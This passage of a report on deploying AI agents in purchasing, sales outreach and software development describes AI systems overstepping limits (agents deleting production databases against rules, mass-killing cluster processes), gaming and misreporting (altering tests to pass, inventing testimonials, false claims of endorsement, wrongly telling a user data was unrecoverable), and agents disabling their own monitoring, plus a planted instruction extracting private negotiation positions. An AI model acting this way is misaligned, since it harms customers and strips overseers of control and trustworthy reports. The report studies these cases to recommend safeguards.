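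The models differed more in the prices they won. All but the weakest closed more than 90% of possible deals. The available gain in a deal is the gap between the buyer's highest price and the seller's lowest. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of it, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro captured 52% despite closing slightly more deals. If a firm would pay up to $1.45 for a carton and the supplier would accept $1.25, the difference between those two models would be worth about $830 on 24,000 cartons. A firm that judges its agent by how many negotiations end in agreement would not see this difference.

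Every model also did worse when the opponent's messages gave useful clues about its attitude. Zhang and colleagues found that warm messages led agents to concede too much, and that pressure made them behave erratically. The effect shrank in all 11 models they retested on real products with a public reference price. A purchasing agent should therefore have an outside reference price, such as last year's price or a market index.

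In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic tested agent-to-agent trading with real goods. It recruited 69 employees, gave each $100, and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded in an office chat channel without asking the employees to approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

Without telling the participants, Anthropic ran three more versions of the same market. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large gaps given an average price of about $20. A Haiku agent sold a broken bicycle for $38, while an Opus agent sold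 the same bicycle to the same person for $65.

The participants barely noticed the difference between the models, rating the fairness of Opus deals at an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people whom each model represented once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. Asking the agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or sales.

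The participants were volunteers trading cheap belongings with colleagues, and a professional buyer would probably notice some bad prices that they missed. Even so, a firm shouldn't judge how well the agent bargains by how satisfied its buyers are. It can compare the agent's prices with a market index, or have people negotiate a random sample of similar contracts.

### Forged documents, biased choices and collusion

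A supplier's paperwork may be false even if it contains no hidden instructions. If a new packaging company sends a forged insurance certificate, for example, an agent can confirm that the dates and amounts look right without finding out whether the insurer issued it. The Decoder reports that in the Wall Street Journal's test, the shopkeeping agent and its manager both accepted a fake board resolution that reporters had produced. At Anthropic, an employee convinced Claudius without any evidence that a whole department had voted for a particular name for its manager. These tests involved older models and internal documents, so they don't show how often a current purchasing agent would accept a forged certificate. Whatever the rate, someone should confirm important documents with whoever issued them, using contact details that didn't come from the supplier.

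The same precaution applies to changed bank details, which only a person should enter. A wrong account number can come from the agent itself as well as from a criminal. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An agent could also make up an account number while copying a supplier's details, which is another reason to keep them in a system it can't edit.

Biased supplier choice is easier to demonstrate in simulations than in real purchasing. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents chose among competing businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so businesses gained far more by answering quickly than by offering better quality. A purchasing agent with this bias would favour the supplier with the fastest software. To prevent that, the firm can hold all quotes until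 the deadline and give them to the agent in random order. It can also repeat the ranking with the order reversed and the suppliers' names removed. If the winner changes, a human buyer should compare the quotes.

Suppliers' agents might collude, keeping prices high without any human agreement between the suppliers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents did this in simulated markets without being told to. It is much less clear whether this happens in real tenders. A buyer who gets three similar quotes for boxes can't easily tell collusion from a rise in the price of cardboard. Checking the quotes against an outside price index helps, as does occasionally inviting a new supplier to bid.

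The firm's own agent might also become too accommodating towards a supplier's agent. Several of the bargaining experiments above found agents that were too agreeable, though none found agents conspiring against their owners. Claudius and its manager sometimes exchanged messages all night, congratulating each other in increasingly mystical language. Two agents that both try to be helpful could agree on a price that suits neither the buyer's budget nor the market. A firm can reduce this risk by limiting the number of rounds and having the agents exchange prices and terms in a fixed format.

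### A negotiation mandate

Before an agent negotiates, the buyer should write down what the agent may agree to. With Pactum's product, according to its *Capture savings*, the customer sets rules and thresholds before launch, and anything outside them goes to the customer's team.

Suppose the furniture maker wants a year's supply of double-walled cartons, 2,000 a month, or 24,000 in all. It paid $1.40 each last year. The mandate might read:

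| Term | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target price | $1.30 | Cardboard prices have fallen about 7% |
| Walk-away price | $1.45 | Another supplier has a standing offer at this price |
| Trade: pay in 15 days, not 30 | Only for at least 1 cent off | It costs the firm about half a cent per carton |
| Trade: delivery every two months | Only for at least 3 cents off | Storage costs the firm 2 cents per carton |
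| Total cap | $34,800 | 24,000 cartons at $1.45, including every extra charge |

The firm should base the walk-away price on its best alternative rather than on the most it could afford, because paying more than that price would be worse than having no deal.

Each trade needs a price so that the agent can compare offers. Say Northgate Packaging asks for $1.42 per carton on the standard terms. The agent offers payment in 15 days for 2 cents off and delivery every two months for another 5 cents off, and Northgate agrees to $1.35. A rival's final price is $1.37 on the standard terms. Early payment and storage add 2.5 cents to Northgate's price, bringing its real cost to $1.375. That is half a cent per carton more than the rival's, or $120 over the year. The agent reports both figures, and the buyer might reasonably decide to stay with Northgate.

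The total cap covers charges that the unit price leaves out. If the rival adds $2,400 for printing plates, its unit price is still $1.37, but the bill rises from $32,880 to $35,280. That total exceeds the cap and works out at $1.47 per carton.

The agent should bring in a buyer if:

- no supplier has offered $1.45 or less after four rounds;
- a supplier offers less than $1.12, which is 20% below last year's price and suggests a mistake or a thinner carton;
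- a supplier wants to change the specification, the length of the contract or the legal terms;
- a message includes new bank details or instructions addressed to an AI;
- only one supplier is still bidding;
- a supplier asks to speak to a person.

Like the sales agent, the purchasing agent needs a notice of limited authority in its first message, saying that only a purchase order approved by a named buyer binds the firm.

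The negotiating model doesn't have to see the whole mandate. Zhu and colleagues' agents revealed their budgets and bargained less hard when the budgets were large, and in the negotiation contest led by MIT researchers, a planted instruction got agents to reveal their private positions. The firm can give the model the target, last year's price and the permitted trades, and keep the walk-away price and the cap in the tool that sends its offers, so that a supplier can't extract them from the model. If the model tries to offer $1.50, the tool blocks the offer and alerts the buyer.

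This might make the agent bargain worse, since the models in TERMS-Bench knew their own limits when they negotiated. The firm can find out by running a few dozen small contracts each way and comparing the prices.

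## Agents that contact sales prospects

A sales agent contacts people who never asked to hear from it, often thousands of them, and many places have laws restricting how it may do so. Purchasing agents meet less resistance because suppliers usually welcome contact that may bring them an order.

### From list to booked meeting

Suppose Halden Sensors wants its agent to find food distributors and book meetings with their heads of operations. The campaign might run under these rules:

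| Step | What the agent may do | When a person takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Build the list | Take contacts from the customer database, a licensed data supplier or a company's own contact page, and record the source | The source is new, or its terms restrict sales use |
| Screen the list | Remove people who have objected and people whose country is unknown | A contact works for a current customer |
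| Choose the channel | Use email where local law allows it, and an AI voice only with recorded consent | Someone asks for a call |
| Send the first message | Use approved wording, within a daily cap | The wording needs to change |
| Follow up | Send up to two reminders, a week apart, and stop at any reply | Nobody needs to, because the sequence ends |
| Answer replies | Answer factual questions from approved sources | The reply is a complaint, or asks for a special price or a promise |
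| Book the meeting | Offer free times and confirm one | A salesperson reads the conversation before the meeting |

Halden chose a limit of two reminders because a third is more likely to annoy a distributor than to persuade one. No general law sets this limit.

The agent should never guess an email address from a person's name and company. If the guess is wrong, the email may reach a stranger or nobody. The agent should also treat "not interested" as an objection, even if the person never uses the word "unsubscribe".

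### Calls and emails in the United States

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A sales call that uses such a voice to reach a mobile phone, including a work mobile, therefore needs the person's prior consent, which FCC rules require in writing. The caller must also identify itself at the start and offer an automatic way to opt out. The restriction also covers home lines but generally not office landlines.

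People can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. If Halden's agent called 1,000 mobiles without consent, the firm could owe between $500,000 and $1.5 million.

Courts have since weakened the FCC's position. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that would have required separate consent for each seller. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, that district courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act. A court could now decide that spoken consent is enough for a sales call. It could also decide that an AI voice isn't artificial, but a firm would be unwise to count on that, because the Act itself covers any "artificial or prerecorded voice".

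The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows commercial email without prior consent, but it sets rules for every such email, including messages to businesses. Each one needs an honest sender name and subject line, a postal address, a clear indication that it is an advertisement, and a working way to opt out. An agent may learn that the subject line "Re: our call" gets more replies, but using it when there was no call would break the rule on subject lines. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per email, and a violation is more serious if the sender used software to generate likely addresses.

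The sender has ten business days to act on an opt-out, but software can do so before the next email goes out.

### Calls and emails in the EU and UK

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires prior consent for marketing emails and automated calls to individuals. A firm may email its existing customers about similar products if it let them opt out when it collected their addresses and lets them opt out in every message. Each country sets its own rules for messages to companies, so an agent has to account for the recipient's country. Germany generally requires consent even for business email, while France allows an unsolicited email about the recipient's work if the recipient can easily object.

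The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies, because a work address that contains a person's name is personal data. The firm needs a legal basis for using it, which for business outreach is usually its legitimate interest in finding customers. If the firm didn't get the address from the person, it must disclose the source by the first message. Once the person objects to marketing, the firm must stop, and the agent must stop adding to that person's sales profile. The firm may keep just enough data to avoid contacting them again.

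Under UK rules, a firm can email a company's employees without consent, although each employee can object. Sole traders and some partnerships count as individuals, so emailing them usually requires consent. A business with a name like "Patel Foods" could be a company, a sole trader or a partnership, so an agent that can't find it in the company register should leave it off the mailing list.

Before a live sales call, a UK firm must check the national do-not-call registers, including the one for companies. Automated calls that play recorded marketing need specific consent, even when they go to a company. That rule was written with recorded messages in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers an AI voice that composes its answers during the call, but getting specific consent avoids the question. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised the maximum fine for breaking the UK marketing rules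 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### When a vendor runs the agent

Halden remains responsible when it hires a vendor. Under CAN-SPAM, the firm whose product an email promotes can be liable, as can the company that sends it. UK rules cover anyone who "instigates" an unlawful message. In the US, a firm can be liable for a vendor's calls under ordinary agency law, for example if it keeps accepting leads it knows came from unlawful calls. Under GDPR, the firm that decides why and how to use the data is responsible for it, even if a vendor does the processing under contract.

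The contract should let Halden see the vendor's consent records and sent messages, and require the vendor to pass on every objection the same day. If the vendor promises to cover Halden's losses, Halden can recover only as much as the vendor is able to pay.

The company Air AI advertised a conversational AI that would replace sales representatives and didn't need to be "trained, managed, or motivated", according to DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025). The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the product often couldn't place calls to businesses, schedule appointments or record email addresses, and that buyers had to script an answer to every possible question. The FTC (2025) also alleged that some buyers lost as much as $250,000 and that Air AI rarely honoured its refund guarantee.

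The FTC and Air AI settled in March 2026, according to National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). The proposed order bans Air AI from selling business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment. The FTC reports that the defendants owe only $50,000, a fifth of what one buyer allegedly lost, because they couldn't pay the full amount.

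Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the FTC now rarely pursues AI companies over how customers might misuse their tools, but still pursues false claims about what the tools can do. Even so, a buyer can't rely on the agency to get its money back. Before signing, Halden could have the vendor's agent make fifty calls to Halden's own staff, who would check whether it booked the right times and took down their addresses correctly. Halden should then pay monthly.

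### Pressure to sell and false claims

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win sales makes it less truthful. The study used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and descriptions of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. A model wrote two pitches for each product. Twenty simulated buyers, played by another language model, commented on both and chose one. The model then learned to imitate the pitches that most buyers preferred. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the buyers' comments.

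El and Zou then compared pitches for 1,024 new products and had a third model check them against the product descriptions.

| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
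| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

In one example, the trained model advertised a "soft and flexible silicone" watch case, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Human readers also preferred pitches from Llama's second version to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The study's headline result, often quoted as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, combines figures from two different versions of the training. The "sales" are wins in head-to-head comparisons, not purchases. The 14% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% in the share of pitches flagged as deceptive. That is small compared with the checker's own variation, since in three separate checks of the untrained Llama's pitches, it flagged between 1.76% and 2.54%. The evidence is stronger with a second set of simulated buyers, where the rate for the same version of Llama rose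 from 2.44% to 3.58%.

Later experiments in other settings support the main idea. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B to bargain, rewarding it only for profit. Training it as a seller lowered its honesty score, which another model assigned on a scale from 0 to 4, by up to 0.72 points. One trained seller pushed the average price above the most that buyers should have paid, so the buyers lost money. Like El and Zou, the researchers trained only small models, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to the models firms usually buy.

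Models can behave this way without special training. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four ready-made models write product listings in a crowded simulated market. Despite instructions to be honest, when the researchers also pressed the models to win, 63% to 80% of the features they added had no support in the product records. Only one rewording of the honesty instruction helped much, a warning that false claims would damage the seller's reputation, and it worked on only two of the models.

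The researchers then made complaints lower a seller's rating and sales. This penalty barely changed the agents' behaviour until the researchers added a short note, shown after a rating fell, that told the agent to reconsider what it had done. With the note and a lasting memory of it, false features fell by 17 to 62 percentage points. The models were older and the buyers were simulated, but the result suggests that a sales agent should be told about complaints soon after it causes them. Halden can also check a claim against the true product records before sending it, which the simulated marketplace couldn't do because it had no access to them.

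Telling a model to act as a sales representative may not improve its advice. In a very small pilot reported in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) gave a model five invented shopping problems, once as a general assistant and once as a sales representative. The sales version proposed a next step in all five cases and the assistant in two, but each clearly chose the right product in only three. Some replies offered things the model could not provide.

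### Customer data in the sales system

A sales agent usually works from a customer relationship management (CRM) system, which may hold other customers' phone numbers and the firm's private estimate of how likely a deal is to close. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the CRM company Salesforce, tested whether agents would protect such data. The researchers built two simulated firms and asked agents running on nine models for customers' details, internal figures and confidential company knowledge.

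With ordinary instructions, the agents refused at most 2.9% of these requests. When told to protect sensitive data, they refused between 1.7% and 62.9%, depending on the model. GPT-4o mini refused most often, but its refusal rate fell from 62.9% on single requests to 47.9% in longer conversations. The instruction to protect data also made some agents worse at their jobs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on customer questions dropped from 38.8% to 33.1%. GPT-4o mini's score didn't drop, but it was only 8.5% to begin with.

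Newer models do better. In each of four scenarios from *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), attackers made 15 attempts to get protected data from each of three recent models. No model leaked the data more than three times in any scenario, and none leaked confidential vendor assessments. But 15 attempts without a leak are too few to rule out a leak rate of nearly one in five.

The wording of the instruction still matters. *Trilemma* (2026) reports that agents running on seven open models disclosed personal information in 71% of cases with no confidentiality instruction, 29% with a moderate one and 1% with a strong one. Labelling the data as confidential is less reliable. In *PrivacyPeek* (2026), only three of ten agents leaked less often in cases where the data itself carried a confidentiality marker.

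Agents can also leak data that nobody directly asked for. In a test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone other than the owner got an agent to disclose a Social Security number and a bank account number from the owner's email. The agent included them as context for another message. A prospect who asks Halden's agent to "send me the background" could receive private data in a similar way.

Halden can avoid most of this by giving the agent a lookup tool that returns only the current prospect's record, without internal fields. For the data the agent does need to see, *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) offers a useful model for a test, in which a customer asks an ordinary question and the answer appears next to a confidential figure, such as the firm's discount guidance. The agent passes if it answers without revealing the figure or denying that it exists.

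### The AI Village emails

AI Village is a public experiment by the non-profit Sage in which AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue open-ended goals. In autumn 2025 its agents tried to promote a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and later a puzzle game. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Village's own account, reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

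The charity Heifer International declined to use the benefits tool, but one agent falsely told the others that the charity had "validated" it. Over dozens of emails, this grew into a claim that Heifer was deploying the tool worldwide. One agent's memory contained both the rejection and the supposed endorsement. In the puzzle campaign, the agents invented testimonials from teachers, and one claimed to have followed a journalist's channel "for years".

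On Christmas Day the agents' goal was to perform random acts of kindness. One of them found Rob Pike's email address in the public records of a software project and sent him a long thank-you note. Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, was furious, even though the email disclosed that an AI had written it. AI Village's summary, quoted by It's FOSS, describes hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers and complaints from two others.

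In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the agents' logs. He argues that the agents' mistakes were to be expected, and that the main problem was that they could email strangers without human review. AI Village responded by instructing the agents not to send unsolicited email. Willison at first thought it should have disabled their email accounts instead, then realised that agents with unrestricted computers could register new ones. A firm can prevent this by running its sales agent without a general web browser and letting it send email only through the firm's mail system.

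### Small error rates and large campaigns

If 0.5% of a campaign's 20,000 emails contain a false claim, 100 emails do. That rate is realistic, since auditors in Tannenbaum's earlier trial found unsupported claims in 0.56% of one website agent's messages. At the same error rate, a human salesperson writing 20 emails a day would take about four years to send 100 emails with false claims.

Reading every email before it is sent would prevent many of these errors, but at 30 seconds each, 20,000 emails would take about 167 hours. Approving standard wording in advance takes much less time. If the agent then writes only one personal sentence per email, it has fewer chances to invent something, and software can require that sentence to match a recorded fact about the prospect's company.

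A daily cap helps mainly with repeated errors. Suppose the agent misreads the specification and gives the wrong accuracy in every email. If it sends all 20,000 at once, every recipient gets the false figure. If it sends at most 400 a day and a person reads some of them each afternoon, the error reaches about 400 people. When errors are scattered, the cap only spreads the 100 false claims over 50 days, unless someone finds and fixes the cause.

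Halden's rules for the agent might be:

- **Do-not-contact list:** All staff, agents and vendors share one list. The mail and phone systems check it at the moment of sending, because someone may have objected since the agent chose its recipients. The agent can add names but can't remove them. If the list is unavailable, nothing goes out.
- **Contact record:** Each person's record shows the source of the data, the country and the permitted channels. If any of these is missing, the system blocks the message.
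- **Daily cap:** The agent starts at 50 first emails a day, and its owner may raise the limit in steps to 400. The cap covers all agents and vendors together, and the agent may approach only two people at any one company.
- **Sampled review:** A person reads 20 sent messages a day, half chosen at random and half from long conversations and the latest part of the day's run. The AI Village agents often started out accurate and began to invent things after five to ten emails, so checking only the first few would have missed much of the problem.
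- **Automatic pause:** The campaign stops if a reviewer finds a false product claim, if more than 3% of emails bounce, or if complaints rise suddenly. A high bounce rate may mean that the agent is guessing addresses.
- **Targets:** A meeting counts only if the prospect attends and the salesperson confirms that the agent's claims were true.

The last rule can change which agent looks best. Suppose one version books 40 meetings, 12 of them with distributors who came because of a false claim, and another books 32, with one such case. The second version has more meetings that count, 31 compared with 28. Halden should pay an outside vendor on the same basis, since a fee for every booking would also pay the vendor for meetings that came from false claims.

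## Agents that write and deploy software

A coding agent can have more freedom than a purchasing or sales agent, because most of its work stays inside the firm and programmers already have good tools for undoing changes. That freedom should end where the agent's work reaches live systems, stored data or the public.

### From task to production

Suppose an agent is fixing the invoice page that adds tax twice. The fix goes through six stages, and the firm can set a limit at each one:

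| Stage | What the agent may do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Read the code, run programs on made-up data, install packages the project already uses | The environment holds no production passwords or customer data and can reach only listed addresses |
| Separate branch (its own copy of the code) | Edit freely | Its account can write only to its own branches |
| Automated tests | Run tests and add new ones | A build server runs the final tests, using settings the agent can't edit |
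| Review | Open a pull request, answer comments and revise | Approval must come from someone other than the agent and the person who gave it the task |
| Merge | Request it | The main branch accepts only code that has passed the tests and the review |
| Deployment | Prepare the release and the steps for reversing it | The deployment system holds the production credentials and releases only approved versions |

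Isolation matters because an agent that can edit code and run tests can do almost anything its surroundings allow. Running the tests also runs the code it has just written. Permissions that look narrow can have the same effect. In June 2026 Anthropic found that nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had let it run some shell commands without asking. Many of their permission rules covered any Python or Node program, which is almost the same as allowing every command. Isolation limits the damage when a rule is too broad, but someone has to configure each new tool or connection.

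An agent can also make a failing test pass by changing the test. If a page shows a total of $140 for a $100 invoice with 20% tax, the agent could change the test's expected total from $120 to $140 instead of correcting the page. The pull request should therefore list changes to existing tests separately. As with a purchase order, approval should lapse if the agent changes anything afterwards.

### What version control can't undo

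Version control makes edits on the agent's own branch easy to reverse. By default, Anthropic's automated reviewer lets an agent upload changes to its working branch but blocks it from changing the main branch directly or deploying to production.

Version control can restore only what someone has saved to it. That excludes code a developer is still working on and, usually, customer databases and uploaded files. Anthropic's reviewer now sees whether a project contains unsaved work before deciding whether to allow a command that could discard that work.

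If an agent writes a credential such as a database password into the code, it stays in the project's history even after someone deletes it from the next version, so the firm has to cancel it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found apparent passwords or keys in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 2.2% of people's, although the rate for Claude Code was 3.3%. Software can scan for passwords and keys before any code leaves the isolated environment.

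Publishing software and changing production systems also have effects that restoring the old code won't reverse. Nobody can recall a file from everyone who downloaded it. If a new invoice page charges too much tax for an hour, restoring the old page doesn't refund the customers who paid.

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes the software that car-rental firms use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's account. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The events went as follows:

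1. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk). Missing control: an automatic stop after a failed login, so that a person decides what happens next.
2. The agent searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Missing control: an isolated environment with no stored credentials.
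3. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. Missing control: a token limited to its purpose.
4. The agent sent Railway a command to delete a volume, on the guess that this would affect only staging. The volume held live data. Missing control: separate accounts for staging and production, with a person's approval for any deletion in production.
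5. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, carried out the deletion immediately. A customer who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Missing control: the same delay for programs.
6. The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. Missing control: a recent backup under a different account, which the firm has practised restoring.

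Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict its tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to get a token produced one with more access than the work needed. The narrower tokens he lists limit which project or environment the holder can reach, so a token for staging alone would have prevented this deletion.

Crane also believed that the recent backups were gone. Railway had other copies offsite and eventually recovered all the data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the Saturday reconstructing those bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 1 May Railway (2026) announced that customers could now undo API deletions within 48 hours as well.

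Any one of the controls in steps 2 to 5 would probably have prevented the loss. The delay is especially valuable because it works even when nobody has foreseen how the agent could reach the data.

Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands, but it deleted the volume anyway. When Crane asked why, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, which Crane calls a confession. A model generates this kind of explanation after the event, and it may not match what led to the action, so investigators should rely on the logs.

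In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying the product and had told the agent to make no changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, a control that PocketOS also needed nine months later.

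### Amazon's outages and its approval rules

Large companies have had similar trouble with access to production. The Financial Times linked a December 2025 outage, which affected a cost-tracking service in one region of Amazon's cloud business, to an AI tool. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool or manual action. It introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

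Worse outages hit Amazon's shop in March 2026. According to NDTV, which cites internal documents obtained by Business Insider, Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million in another on 5 March. The second followed a production change made without the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon then reportedly began a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 critical systems, which required engineers to document each change, have two people review it, and pass automated reliability checks.

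Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon responds that only one incident involved an AI tool and that no AI-written code was involved. It says an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

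The reported rule and Amazon's denial are compatible, because the rule covers certain systems regardless of who writes the code. This design is sensible because a rule limited to AI-written code would not have covered the engineer who followed the tool's advice, and developers often can't say which lines an agent wrote. The deployment system should also block any change without a recorded approval, so that nobody can skip the process, as reportedly happened on 5 March.

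### Limiting how far a bad release spreads

Reviewers will miss some faults, so the firm should release new versions gradually. Suppose a shop takes 10,000 orders an hour and a faulty version breaks its checkout for half an hour. The shop loses 5,000 orders if every customer gets the new version at once, but only about 50 if 1% of customers get it first, provided that software monitors the error rate and restores the old version automatically.

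The same precaution should cover changes to settings and data. *When nobody checks the work* (Roda) illustrates why with two failures from November 2026. Microsoft's cloud office services went down for about a day, and the US aviation regulator halted departing flights for more than four hours. Nobody has linked either failure to AI. Each began with a routine change whose effects the existing safeguards failed to contain. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) likewise traces the past year's worst outages to configuration, data and automation rather than pull requests.

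Agents make gradual release more important because they deploy software so often. Agents now start more than half of the roughly six million daily deployments at the hosting company Vercel, up from under 3% six months earlier, according to paddo. Many of these deployments are previews that customers never see.

Urgent fixes create pressure to skip stages. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that firms are hurrying to repair security flaws uncovered by AI, and that some of the repairs have caused outages. An urgent fix can go to the front of the review queue, but it still needs to be released gradually.

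### Three actions that Anthropic blocked

In another case inside the company, Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped an agent that tried, during a long session, to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

Anthropic picked these examples, and its reviewer misses some overeager actions, but fixed limits could have stopped the actions in all three examples. The network can block public sharing sites. The cluster can let an agent stop only jobs it started, and no more than ten at a time. The access system can limit the agent to a short list of roles that excludes administrator.

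In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. An agent must not administer its own monitor, so its account should have no rights over the logs, the alert rules or the reviewer's settings. If a coding task requires a change to any of these, a person outside the agent's team should make it.

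### Review when agents write most of the code

The best recent data on code review comes from companies that sell measurement tools to engineering managers. One of them, Faros, analysed records from 22,000 developers. *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), the edition that explains its method, compared each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use. In the newest figures, from *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), pull requests grew by 71.8% on average, work spent four times as long in testing, and monthly incidents rose by 125.4%.

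Incidents per pull request rose by 14.5%, compared with 242.7% in the dataset from April. If the incident figures cover the same teams, the number of pull requests roughly doubled, so most of the extra incidents came from more changes rather than riskier ones. Faros also reports a 76.3% rise in merges without review. If that figure is for the number of merges rather than their share, and total merges also doubled, the unreviewed share fell slightly.

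*State of AI Impact in Engineering* (Reock) covers more than 500 organisations. Output per engineer rose 37% over four quarters, and the typical pull request nearly doubled in size. Multiplying the two gives up to 2.7 times as much code to review per engineer, though the output measure already partly accounts for complexity. Developers found the code easier to understand but were less confident that their changes wouldn't break something.

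Reviewers may also trust AI-written code too much because it looks polished. In a New Relic survey that Faros cites, 94% of 200 technology leaders rated AI-written code above human code at review, yet 78% reported more production incidents.

Many changes by agents get little independent review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 merged pull requests by agents in public projects in May and June 2026, and 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that when somebody reviews an agent's change, it is most often only the person who ran the agent. That person knows the task well but shares the agent's assumptions. If a developer wrongly tells the agent that all listed prices exclude tax, the same developer will probably approve a change based on that mistake.

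The usual rule that someone other than the author must approve a change can fail when the author is an agent. If the agent has its own account, the developer who ran it counts as a second person and can approve the change alone. If it works through a developer's account, colleagues may not realise that an agent wrote the code. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a fintech startup, engineers were asked whether they could tell when an agent had written code under a developer's account. A firm can solve both problems by recording on each pull request which agent wrote it and who gave the task, and by not counting that person's approval.

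Agents can do some of the reviewing. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that they can replace human reviewers, because an agent can consider the whole file, its history and every test at once, and applies the same scrutiny at any hour. Faros ran an AI review on 28 merged pull requests that people had approved, and it reported critical problems in all 28. This could mean that people miss a lot or that the AI raises too many false alarms. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the AI flagged every pull request.

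As in purchasing, a reviewing agent may also miss the same problems as the agent whose work it checks. A firm could reasonably have an agent review every change first, and accept its approval alone only for changes that are easy to reverse and affect nothing important, such as rewording a help page. Changes to payments, logins, stored data or the release process need a person's approval. The firm can test the reviewing agent with planted faults, as it would test a human approver.

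Even then, agents can write more than people can read. Suppose five developers each spend an hour a day on review and read 300 lines, for a total of 1,500. If agents open twenty 150-line pull requests a day, the team falls 7,500 lines behind in a five-day week. The firm could leave the least risky half to the reviewing agent. It could also stop agents from opening new pull requests while more than ten are waiting, so that the team doesn't clear the queue by approving changes unread.

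### Proofs that replace some of the reading

For some code, a mathematical proof can replace much of the review. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. The agent then writes a proof that the code meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A small, trusted program checks each step and rejects any proof with a gap, so it doesn't matter that an agent wrote the proof.

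Until recently, formal verification took too long for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

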